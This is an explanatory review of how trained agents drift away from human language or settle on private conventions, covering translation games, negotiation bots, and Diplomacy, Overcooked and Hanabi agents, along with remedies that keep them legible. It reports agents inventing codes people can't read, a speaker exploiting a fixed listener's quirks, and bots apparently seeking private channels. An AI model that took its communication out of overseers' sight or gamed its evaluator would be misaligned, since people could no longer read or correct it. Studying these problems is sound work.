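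The example doesn't fully explain the Facebook result, because those agents started with English. In the two-word game, a pair that started close to English would stay there. But a negotiator can word the same offer in many ways, and the reward is the same for each wording if the partner responds well. The credit rule may also have helped the agents drift away from English. A pointless repetition in a successful conversation gets credit along with the useful words, and a partner that is also learning can adapt to it.

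Lewis and colleagues did not measure the divergence or test the two safeguards separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. With both in place, perplexity on human messages rose only slightly after RL, from 5.47 to 5.86 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Lewis and colleagues note that even this increase may partly reflect different decisions about what to offer. Later work on translating agents measured this kind of divergence and compared remedies.

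### The shutdown story

The paper described the divergence and the safeguards when it appeared in June 2017, weeks before the alarming headlines. One in the *Telegraph* read "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Many stories quoted an exchange in which one agent wrote "i i can i i i everything else" and the other repeated "to me" over and over.

The agents first learned English, but in some early experiments the researchers then rewarded them only for achieving their goals. After thousands of conversations, the agents used words in ways that people wouldn't. The researchers stopped those experiments and changed the training because they wanted agents that could talk to people. A Facebook spokesperson gave a similar reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying that the researchers had not set out to study invented language.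 Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to Business Standard.

Some corrections introduced a different error. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the panic but attributed the strange messages to a software bug. Lewis's account suggests that the training worked as designed but did not reward the agents for using English.

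It is also unclear how much the strange messages meant. Batra gave the example of repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates the first agent's message as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Both readings are plausible, but the paper doesn't test what such messages conveyed. One test would be to replace the repeated words and see whether the partner's decision changed.

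### Agents that start with no language

The Facebook agents drifted from a language they had already learned. Other agents start with meaningless symbols, so people can't read their codes without working out what each symbol stands for. But a code can have a structure that makes it easier to learn, such as separate symbols for "red" and "square" instead of one symbol for each object.

Kottur, Moura, Lee and Batra (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied when such structure develops. One agent, the answerer, sees one of 64 possible objects, which vary in colour, shape and style, with four options for each. The other, the questioner, has to find out two of these three attributes. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The agents get a reward only if the questioner identifies both attributes correctly.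 The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For instance, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. This codebook worked perfectly in training but had no entries for new objects. With 12 answer symbols, the agents had enough to name every colour, shape and style, but they still didn't use one symbol for each. The meaning of an answer depended on the question and the round.

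Structure appeared only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then always used one symbol to ask about colour and another to ask about shape. The answer "1" meant blue after the first and triangle after the second. A person could learn this code from a list of three questions and twelve answers, although the researchers didn't test it on people. They changed the vocabulary and the memory together in this last step, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

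All three codes earned full reward in training, so the reward can't explain why one was more structured than the others. That code was more structured because the restrictions ruled out the codebook.

Softer pressures can also work. In Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, agents move around a simulated plane that contains coloured landmarks. One agent may have the private goal of getting another to a particular landmark, so they need to communicate. They have up to 20 symbols with no assigned meanings, and training includes a reward for using symbols that are already popular:

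reward for symbol k = ln( nₖ / (α + n − 1) )

Here nₖ is the number of times the agents have used the symbol, n is the total for all symbols, and α is a constant that sets how readily new symbols can appear. If α is small, a symbol that makes up half of all messages gets about ln 0.5 ≈ −0.7 and one that makes up 1% gets about −4.6, so using a rare synonym brings a larger penalty.

The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and other agents, and combined them. They usually sent the symbol for "go to" before the colour, because the listener could then start moving before receiving the destination. When there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it. Mordatch and Abbeel found that training in varied situations helped the agents form reusable symbols. This fits the earlier evidence from *CoinRun* that variety can produce interpretable features without human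 examples.

The English labels in the published examples can make this language look more human than it was. Mordatch and Abbeel added words such as "GOTO" and "RED" after training, once they had worked out how the agents used the symbols. Working out the meanings was feasible with a small vocabulary and visible actions, but would be much harder if the agents were discussing something an observer couldn't see. The agents also didn't always need symbols. When the researchers disabled the symbols, some agents pointed with their gaze, led others to the landmark or pushed them there.

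### Long messages for common meanings

Human languages tend to have short words for common meanings, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether machines would develop the same pattern. A speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a message of up to 30 symbols, from which a listener had to identify the input. The most common input appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

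The agents succeeded, but all their messages were long, and the most common inputs got the longest ones. People tend to do the opposite, using shorter words for more common things. The average length, weighted by frequency, was 29.40 symbols for agents with a 40-symbol alphabet, compared with 3.68 letters for the 1,000 most common English words.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the cause to the listener. Even before training, the listener's network represented long messages more distinctly than short ones, so long messages were easier to tell apart. People save effort by keeping common words short, but the speaker had no penalty for sending more symbols. When the researchers added one, the average message length fell to 7.22 and common inputs got shorter messages. If the penalty was too strong, the agents failed to develop a working code.

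Kahn describes the Facebook agents' code as an efficient shorthand, but their messages were full of repetition, as were those of Chaabouni and colleagues' agents. This complicates the idea that machines invent private languages because such languages are more efficient. If agents aren't penalized for long messages, they can earn full reward with a wasteful code.

It also shows that the same pressure can have different effects depending on where agents start. A length penalty could push agents that speak English towards private abbreviations. Here it made the word lengths of an invented code more like those of human language, but the symbols were no easier to read.

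### Language-model negotiators

Fears of a secret language returned in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to ask for private channels. Kahn points out that these agents were deployed language models with fixed weights, so posting on the site didn't train them. They had learned from human text that includes science fiction, requests for private chats and probably news stories about the Facebook experiment. One researcher checked three widely shared screenshots and found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Kahn thinks private codes could still develop if future agents learn continuously through RL while cooperating with each other.

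*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test of current models. Five agents work on separate programming tasks with private deadlines but share one machine for running code. They bid credits for time on it, can send each other private messages, and then vote on the schedule. The researchers ran up to four tasks in a row with each of eight language models.

As the tasks went on, the agents formed alliances, returned favours and cited rules they had agreed earlier, though some of these arrangements later collapsed into bidding wars. When agents could revise their bids, the share of their contributions that made or cited rules rose from 32.8% in the first task to 72.8% in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48.0% to 36.8%. Memory was essential for the alliances. The model GLM-5.3 formed them in 27% of rounds with memory and in none without it.

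Kumar and colleagues found no matching drift in language. The agents' phrasing remained very similar across tasks, both in single words and in three-word sequences. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to about 12%, but this would happen in almost any long series of texts on the same subject. Two models increasingly wrote about rules and commitments, but in ordinary English.

The experiment didn't update the agents' weights. Only their notes and reports carried over from one task to the next, so the experiment doesn't test the process that changed the Facebook agents' language. The language measures also covered the agents' private reasoning, whereas a shared code would be most likely to appear in their messages to each other. And stable wording doesn't rule out private meanings like those in the image game.

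SCARCE shows that agents can develop new ways of cooperating, including alliances that shut others out, while still writing readable English. It is not a direct test, which would train both negotiators on the results of their deals and then check whether an outsider could predict those deals from the messages.

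## A translation game that measures language drift

Lewis and colleagues found ways to limit drift in their negotiating agents but didn't measure it. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela measured drift with a translation game. A sender translates a French sentence into English, and a receiver translates that English into German. Only the German affects the reward. The researchers also had a human English version of every sentence, so they could check at any point how closely the sender's English matched it.

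### The game and its score

Both agents first learned from human translations of TED talks. They then played the game with captions of about 30,000 photographs. The sender's reward was the log probability that the receiver gave to the correct German caption:

R = ln p(German caption | English message)

If the receiver gives the correct caption a probability of 0.01, the reward is about −4.6, and if it gives 0.1, the reward is about −2.3. RL trained the sender to increase this reward. The receiver learned to predict the correct German from whatever the sender wrote, so it could adapt to strange English. This training did not use the human English captions.

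The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how much of a translation also appears in a human version:

BLEU = 100 × min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the human version, c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the human version. The exponential term lowers the score of translations that are too short.

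For example, one human caption reads "a child sitting on a rock formation", and one sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Four of the sender's eight words match (a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the human caption), as do two of its seven two-word sequences. None of the longer sequences match, which would make this sentence's BLEU score zero, so researchers add up the counts over many sentences before calculating BLEU. The receiver still translated this message into exactly the right German.

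Training did not reward the sender for ending its messages, and it tended to repeat itself. Since extra words lower BLEU, Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence. With this cap, a drop in English BLEU was better evidence that the language itself had changed.

### What the agents gained and lost

The table shows the main results. "Likely English" means that the sender also received a reward for messages to which a separate language model assigned high probability.

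| Training in the game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, with the sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German reward and likely English (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German reward and likely English (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| German reward, likely English (captions) and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

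Rewarding only the German translation raised the German score by 8.21 points and cut the English score by more than half. But most of the German gain didn't require drift. When the sender was frozen, its English stayed the same, and the German score still rose by 6.07 points because the receiver learned the language of captions. Letting the sender change raised the German score by only another 2.14 points and lowered the English score by 14.80 points.

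Some of the drift looked like noise, such as the word "table" repeated several times in a row, but some of it was a new vocabulary. In one run, the sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where a person had written "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on this meaning during the game.

The reward for likely English adds a second term to the sender's reward, and image grounding adds a third:

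R = ln p(German | message) + β₁ ln p(message) + β₂ ln p(image | message)

The second term comes from the language model, which is not given the French sentence or the photograph. For a picture of two elephants and a lion, it would score "democracy is a political system" as highly as a correct caption. The third term comes from a network trained to match photographs with human captions, so it rewards messages that fit the picture.

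The two terms mostly restored different kinds of words. On a set of TED talks, senders trained only on the German reward produced the word "to" in 22% of the places where the human translation had it. The language model raised this to 55%, but raised the figure for nouns only from 38% to 39%. Adding images raised the figure for nouns to 43% and for verbs from 18% to 26%. Images improved English BLEU by a modest 1 to 2 points, but they did so with every language model the researchers tried, including one trained on all their English text combined.

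### Why the constrained agents did better

The constraints improved the German as well as the English. This is surprising because the unconstrained sender could have used good English if that helped. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrow the sender's search. The sender chooses from about 20,000 word pieces at each position and gets one score for the whole message, so it can easily settle on a poor code. The receiver had also learned from human English, so it could translate messages more easily when they were close to English.

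The language models can't have helped mainly by giving the sender extra knowledge about captions, because the one trained on Wikipedia accounted for 2.37 points of German improvement, compared with 3.15 for the one trained on captions.

A replication by Lu and colleagues supports the idea that the search was the problem. It used the same game but let the receiver's errors adjust the sender word by word, which gives much more detailed feedback than a single score. With this method, unconstrained agents reached 27.11 in German, close to the best constrained agents in the original study, but their English still collapsed to 14.50. Constraints therefore seem to help performance most when the training method is weak.

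This also explains why the result doesn't contradict a recent theorem. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that any fixed limit on drift in a reasoning model also limits the highest reward it could reach. The theorem is about the best possible model, while the translation game measures the agents that training produces. Agents far below their maximum reward can benefit from a constraint even if it lowers that maximum. The theorem also doesn't show that higher reward requires less readable text, because its definition of drift also covers the model's answers. A model that kept its human wording and only became more certain of correct answers could count as drifting. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested the theorem by experiment.

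### Drift that BLEU can't detect

The translation game shows two of the three kinds of drift that Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish. Repeating "table" is structural drift, and calling a child a "punk" is semantic drift. In the third kind, pragmatic drift, agents attach private meanings to ordinary sentences, which BLEU can fail to detect. If the sender wrote "jacket" for black jackets and "coat" for brown ones, every caption could be good English, and no human reader would notice that the choice of word indicated the colour.

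Detecting pragmatic drift requires a listener that hasn't adapted to the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the speakers in their image game with people and with a machine listener that was trained on human captions and then frozen. When the speaker was trained on captions and reward together, the frozen listener succeeded 71% of the time, the same as people and far below the speaker's training partner. When the speaker chose among sampled captions, the frozen listener succeeded 84% of the time, close to the figure for people. A frozen listener can therefore substitute for human tests, at least for speakers that haven't trained with it.

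The frozen listener is a less reliable substitute for people once it provides the reward. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers with it, the speaker with a KL penalty improved from 69% to 75% with human listeners. But the speaker trained on captions and reward together reached 80% with the frozen listener and only 68% with human listeners. That speaker had probably learned to exploit the frozen listener's quirks, even though the listener couldn't adapt to it.

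Other pressures can change the language even if the listener stays fixed. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker to summarise a passage so that a frozen listener could answer a question about it. Without any penalty, the summaries grew from about 50% to more than 70% of the passage's length. A penalty on length made them telegraphic, with fewer words like "the" and "of". A penalty on text to which the listener assigned low probability largely avoided this, because leaving out small words makes a sentence less probable. None of the penalties made the speaker more grammatical than it was at the start.

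### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues wanted to prevent drift without adding a language model, images or more human examples. Their method, seeded iterated learning, borrows from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. It starts with a sender and receiver that have already learned from human translations, called the students, and repeats these steps:

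1. Copy the students to create a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the German reward for 4,000 steps, during which their English may start to drift.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions into English, always choosing the most probable next word.
4. Train the student sender to imitate these translations, but only for 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to understand it for 300 steps.
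6. Use the improved students to start the next round.

The short imitation phase tends to filter out some of the teacher's strange habits and keep its better translations, because a student that sees a limited number of examples learns regular patterns more easily than odd exceptions. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In a simpler game with made-up words, the filtering weakened when students copied the teacher's full word probabilities for longer, as this explanation predicts.

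The method kept English BLEU at 29.40, almost exactly where it started, and raised German BLEU to 28.29. But it has to continue for as long as the reward training does. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with reward alone, the English soon deteriorated while the German kept improving.

### Human examples during self-play

A more direct remedy is to keep training on human examples during the game. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, call this family of methods supervised self-play. They found that agents needed fewer human examples to learn the human language when the examples came before self-play than when they came after.

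A small game with ten words shows why. The agents had human examples for only four of the words. If they learned those four first, they developed sensible meanings for the rest through self-play. If they invented a language first, later training on the human examples corrected the four words but not the others, so different words ended up with the same meaning. This is evidence against letting agents invent a language and translating it into a human one afterwards. Even agents given invented languages with the same structure as the target language needed three times as many human examples as agents that began with the target language.

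In a harder game with photographs and English captions, agents that trained on one round of human examples and then switched permanently to self-play did much worse with human captions than agents that alternated between the two. Each block of self-play made the alternating agents worse at English, but the next block of human examples made them better than they had been before.

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues combined the two kinds of training at every step:

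loss = task loss + α × loss on human translations

A larger α keeps the agents closer to human translations. The table compares this approach, called interleaved supervision, with the others. The last column shows how often a separate network picked the right photograph out of 20 using the English message.

| Training in the game | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
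| None | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| Receiver only, with the sender frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| German reward only | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| German reward only, with limited length | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Interleaved supervision, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Interleaved supervision, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Interleaved supervision, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

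With α at 1, interleaved supervision preserved the English without lowering the German score compared with reward alone. With α at 5, it produced the best English but lowered the German score by about 2.5 points. Limiting the length of messages raised English BLEU by almost 9 points, but a language model still assigned the messages nearly as low a probability as the unlimited ones. A sender can therefore look more fluent by BLEU just because it writes less.

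These scores were taken when each method's German was best, so they don't show a problem that appeared later in training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, trained the agents for longer and found that interleaved supervision suddenly stopped preserving their English after about 150,000 steps. At the same point, the task and the human translations began to push the sender's weights in opposite directions, possibly because the translations came from TED talks and the task used captions. Raising α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. The evidence is a correlation, so the conflict may not have caused the collapse.

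Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its senders, though they wrote probable English, were worse at predicting what human translators had written. The paper's solution, supervised seeded iterated learning, adds human translations to the teacher's training, while the student still only imitates the teacher. This also avoided the collapse, finished with the highest English BLEU and predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as interleaved supervision. Adding human translations to the student's training instead was unstable and worked less well.

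### Several tasks with one listener

A private meaning can survive in one task because only one speaker and one listener need to agree on it. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) tried to prevent this by making one listener work with several speakers, each with a different task.

They first prove that this works in a simple game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, who presses a button. The pair earns a reward if the executor presses red after a triangle or blue after a square. Let s be the probability that the instructor sends the correct English instruction, and e the probability that the executor follows the English meaning. As in the earlier game with a hat and a ball, the reward moves each agent towards English only if the other uses the English meanings more than half the time, so the change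 in e is proportional to s − ½. If s + e starts below 1, both fall to 0, and the pair succeeds with reversed meanings. For example, an executor that initially follows English 70% of the time will still learn the reversed code if the instructor initially sends the correct English instruction 20% of the time.

Now add a second task with its own instructor, in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the two instructors say "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor serves both, so

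change in e ∝ s₁ − s₂

If the instructors start out the same, the change is zero at first. But as long as e is above ½, the reward raises s₁ and lowers s₂, since English now requires opposite instructions in the two tasks. This makes s₁ − s₂ positive, and the executor moves towards English. The proof covers only agents this simple, and it requires an executor that starts out following English more than half the time.

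Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in a strategy game where players build armies. The agents first learned from 76,045 human instructions paired with the actions that followed, and then from winning and losing. The instructor could choose only from 500 instructions that people had written, so only their meaning could drift. Some executors trained on the original rules alone, and others on three versions with different unit strengths.

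With an instructor that had only imitated people, the multitask executor won 60.7% of games and the single-task executor won 48.4%. However, the multitask executor had played three times as many games in total. When the single-task executor played the same number, it won 59.2%. In three similar tests with other unfamiliar instructors, the multitask executor led by 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points when both had equal practice. Multitask training helped, but extra practice explains much of the original gap.

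Multitask executors also built the wrong unit less often, though they still made many such mistakes. The meaning of "swordman" drifted most. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so an executor that built a spearman when told to build a swordman tended to win more. The reward therefore favoured the misunderstanding, whereas in the two-button game the reversed code earned only as much reward as English.

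### What each remedy preserved

All of these remedies began with agents that had learned from human data. They differ in how much more of it they needed once training switched to the reward.

| Remedy | What it preserved | Human data used during reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the sender | All of its English, at a large cost in German | None for the sender |
| Rewarding likely English | Mostly grammar and common words | English text, through a language model |
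| Adding image grounding | More of the meaning | Photographs with human captions |
| Seeded iterated learning | English at its starting level | None |
| Interleaved supervision | English at its starting level, until a late collapse | Human translations throughout |
| Supervised seeded iterated learning | English, without the late collapse | Human translations throughout |
| Multitask training | Some of the meaning of fixed instructions | A list of human instructions |

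Seeded iterated learning is the method most relevant to whether systems need human data to stay legible. Its results suggest that a system can keep a human language without seeing more human examples if something else in its training favours the language it already has. Its agents also outperformed the unconstrained ones in German, so preventing drift does not have to reduce performance in the translation game.

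There is less evidence that people can understand the resulting English. In Lu and colleagues' human evaluation, 22 people compared pairs of English translations. When they could also see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning to reward alone in 88% of comparisons. They showed no statistically significant preference among seeded iterated learning, interleaved supervision and the original sender. This test measures the quality of the translation, but not whether the receiver had attached private meanings to its words.

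### Small models and larger ones

The translation agents were tiny by current standards, with a single recurrent layer of 256 units in each encoder and decoder. Stöpler and colleagues' more recent speaker has about 60 million parameters. Large language models first learn from far more human text, which could make their English more stable, but they then train for longer and on harder tasks.

Recent studies of larger models show drift but don't test these remedies. Sullivan and Koller used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to study when drift occurs. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in games of cooperation and conflict, and some of the unsuccessful runs ended in language drift, with agents often failing to follow the required answer format. The paper traces the drift to a technical fault in which the probabilities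 used for training no longer matched those of the text the model had generated. Grounding or varied partners might not help with this kind of drift, because it comes from a faulty update rather than from a private code that earns more reward.

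## Playing and driving alongside people

Agents can develop private conventions even without exchanging words. For example, a cook that always walks clockwise round a kitchen relies on its partners doing the same, as they always do in self-play. Whether such habits cause problems when agents play with people depends on the game.

### Why some games forgive strange play

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play algorithms converge on a minimax strategy. This strategy gets the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced game, a player using it won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A chess program therefore doesn't need information about how people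 play.

This guarantee does not hold when agents have to cooperate. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, an example adapted from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They score 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 if they bump into each other. Both conventions score 1, so a pair of agents that starts from random settings is equally likely to learn either.

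Now suppose 90% of people keep right. An agent that learned to keep right scores 0.9 with them, and one that learned to keep left scores 0.1. Over many training runs the average is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin to pick a side. Further self-play can't help, because each agent already has a perfect score with its copy. The agent needs evidence about people, or the ability to watch its partner and adjust.

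Games with more than two players can cause the same problem even if only one player can win, because players may need each other's help along the way.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players need allies to do well. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through moves, for example by using an army to support a neighbour's attack. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports.

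A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Otherwise, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after correcting for luck.

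In the seven-player game, by contrast, DORA and SearchBot, an agent built on human games, each scored below an equal share of 14.3% when playing alone against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0%, and SearchBot scored only 1.1%.

DORA's conventions were foreign to a separately trained DORA as well as to agents that had learned from people. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second version from a different random start and played one copy of each version against six of the other. The lone copy scored just 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which version it was. If two allies each attack and expect the other's support, neither attack gets the support it needs, although either plan would have worked if both had chosen it.

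The researchers also applied a similar training method to networks that had first learned from human games. The resulting agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs, so the starting point seems to have determined which conventions the agent learned. However, to get this result, the researchers had to stop training early and keep using the original human-trained network to propose moves during self-play.

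### Planning near a human policy

A more direct remedy is to keep the agent close to human play while it plans. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their method piKL. It starts with an anchor policy τ, which imitates human games, and looks for a policy π that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

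Here Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities must sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so the derivative must be the same for every action:

Q(a) − λ ln( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The agent starts with the human probability of each action and raises or lowers it according to the reward.

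Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but A has an expected reward of 0.3 and B has 0.4. The agent plays B 22% of the time when λ is 1, 40% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. As λ approaches 0, the agent picks whichever action has the highest expected reward. If λ instead grows towards infinity, e^(Q(a)/λ) approaches 1 for every action, so the agent imitates people.

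If two actions have the same expected reward, e^(Q(a)/λ) is the same for both, so their relative probabilities depend only on human habit, even if λ is tiny. The agent in the corridor needed this kind of tie-breaker, which doesn't reduce its reward. But if the anchor gives an action zero probability, the agent will never choose it, however good it is.

In Diplomacy, Q(a) depends on what the other players do, and they are planning too. The full method therefore recalculates every player's policy many times, each time against actions sampled from the other players' policies. When λ is 0, the method becomes an ordinary search for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

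Jacob and colleagues tested several values of the weight λ. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitators. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves more accurately than unrestricted search. DORA matched only 29.1% of human moves.

In chess, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that adding search made Maia worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues used different settings that kept the search closer to Maia's own policy. This raised the accuracy of the strongest Maia model they tested from 53.2% to 54.3%, so planning doesn't by itself make play less human.

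### A tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues then combined piKL with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. It treats the other players as a mixture of types, some with a high λ, who stay close to human habits, and some with a low λ, who mostly pursue reward. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a λ of only 0.0001, which pulls it only weakly towards human moves. Its compatibility with people therefore comes largely from how it expects them to play.

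The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was playing, but not which player it was. The ranks below include only the 43 players, human or machine, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play near a human policy, higher λ | 27% | 1 |
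| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play near a human policy, lower λ | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | RL against imitators of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA still scored close to an equal share, so self-play made it a mediocre but not hopeless player among people.

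Starting with human data was not enough to keep play human-like. In a separate comparison, an agent that started with networks trained on human data and continued with ordinary self-play became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, as DORA did. Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves accurately. Language drift in the translation game was similar to the self-play agent's decline, since agents that started with good English lost it when trained on reward alone.

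Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". But the experts disagreed about much else, with one calling Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another very weak.

### Cooking with a varied set of partners

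Carroll and colleagues paired 60 people with agents in five kitchens from the cooking game *Overcooked*. The self-play agents behaved rigidly. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with people going the other way until those people yielded.

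The researchers trained another agent with a partner that imitated people. Human data shaped only the partner, and the agent learned from reward. It outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

This result may have occurred because the agent learned how people behave, or simply because it benefited from a partner less predictable than a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues considered the second explanation unlikely, but later evidence makes it more plausible.

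*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* replaced the human model with a varied set of artificial partners. The researchers trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the beginning, middle and end of training, which gave 96 partners with a wide range of skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to work with all of them, a method they call fictitious co-play.

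In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more dishes with the new agent than with an agent trained with a human model, and they preferred the new agent as a partner. It also used the two pots about equally, as people did, although its training included no human play.

When the researchers removed the unskilled partners from training and kept only the fully trained ones, deliveries with a stand-in for a human partner fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. The agent seems to have needed practice with partners that stand still, make mistakes or change course.

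The comparison doesn't show that variety is better than human data in general, because the rival agent's human model learned from only half the data from five recorded games per kitchen. Fictitious co-play also needs a reward that matches what people want. If someone prefers to cook a dish that earns fewer points, training with the 96 partners probably hasn't prepared the agent for it.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately trained partners to follow different conventions. Its agent, CoMeDi, was the only one in the *Overcooked* study to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. Ordinary self-play produced a convention that worked well in only half of the situations that were specific to one convention.

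*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared human models trained on Carroll and colleagues' recordings with the people themselves, and found that the models missed part of the range of human behaviour. Tests with real people are therefore important, because an agent can do well with a simulated human and still fail with some real ones.

### Avoiding private signals in Hanabi

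In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints about what to play. Self-play agents can assign a private meaning to a hint, as with the "red" hint described earlier.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues developed two methods that discourage such signals without human data. The first, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game. Suppose two agents must meet in a park with ten identical benches and one fountain, but can't arrange where beforehand. They score 1 for meeting at a bench and 0.9 for meeting at the fountain. Agents trained by self-play may learn to meet at bench 7 and score 1, but a stranger has no reason to pick bench 7. Other-play shuffles the bench numbers separately for each agent during training. Two agents that both choose a bench then meet only one time in ten, so they learn to go to the fountain.

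The second method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a simple fixed policy, such as one that moves at random. When the agent receives a hint of "red", it then infers only which cards are red, because a random player's choice of hint carries no other information.

Both methods help an agent avoid arbitrary conventions, but the agent can't learn from them which conventions people use. In the corridor, left and right are symmetrical, so other-play scores 0.5 on average, no better than ordinary self-play. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that methods without human data, including these two and fictitious co-play, had worked to some extent in simplified settings but had not been shown to compete with people in large cooperative games. Jacob and colleagues also applied their penalty to Hanabi. The resulting agent scored much higher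 than pure imitation and predicted human moves at least about as well.

### Driving without human examples

Each driver has their own destination, but all drivers have to agree on conventions about who goes first.

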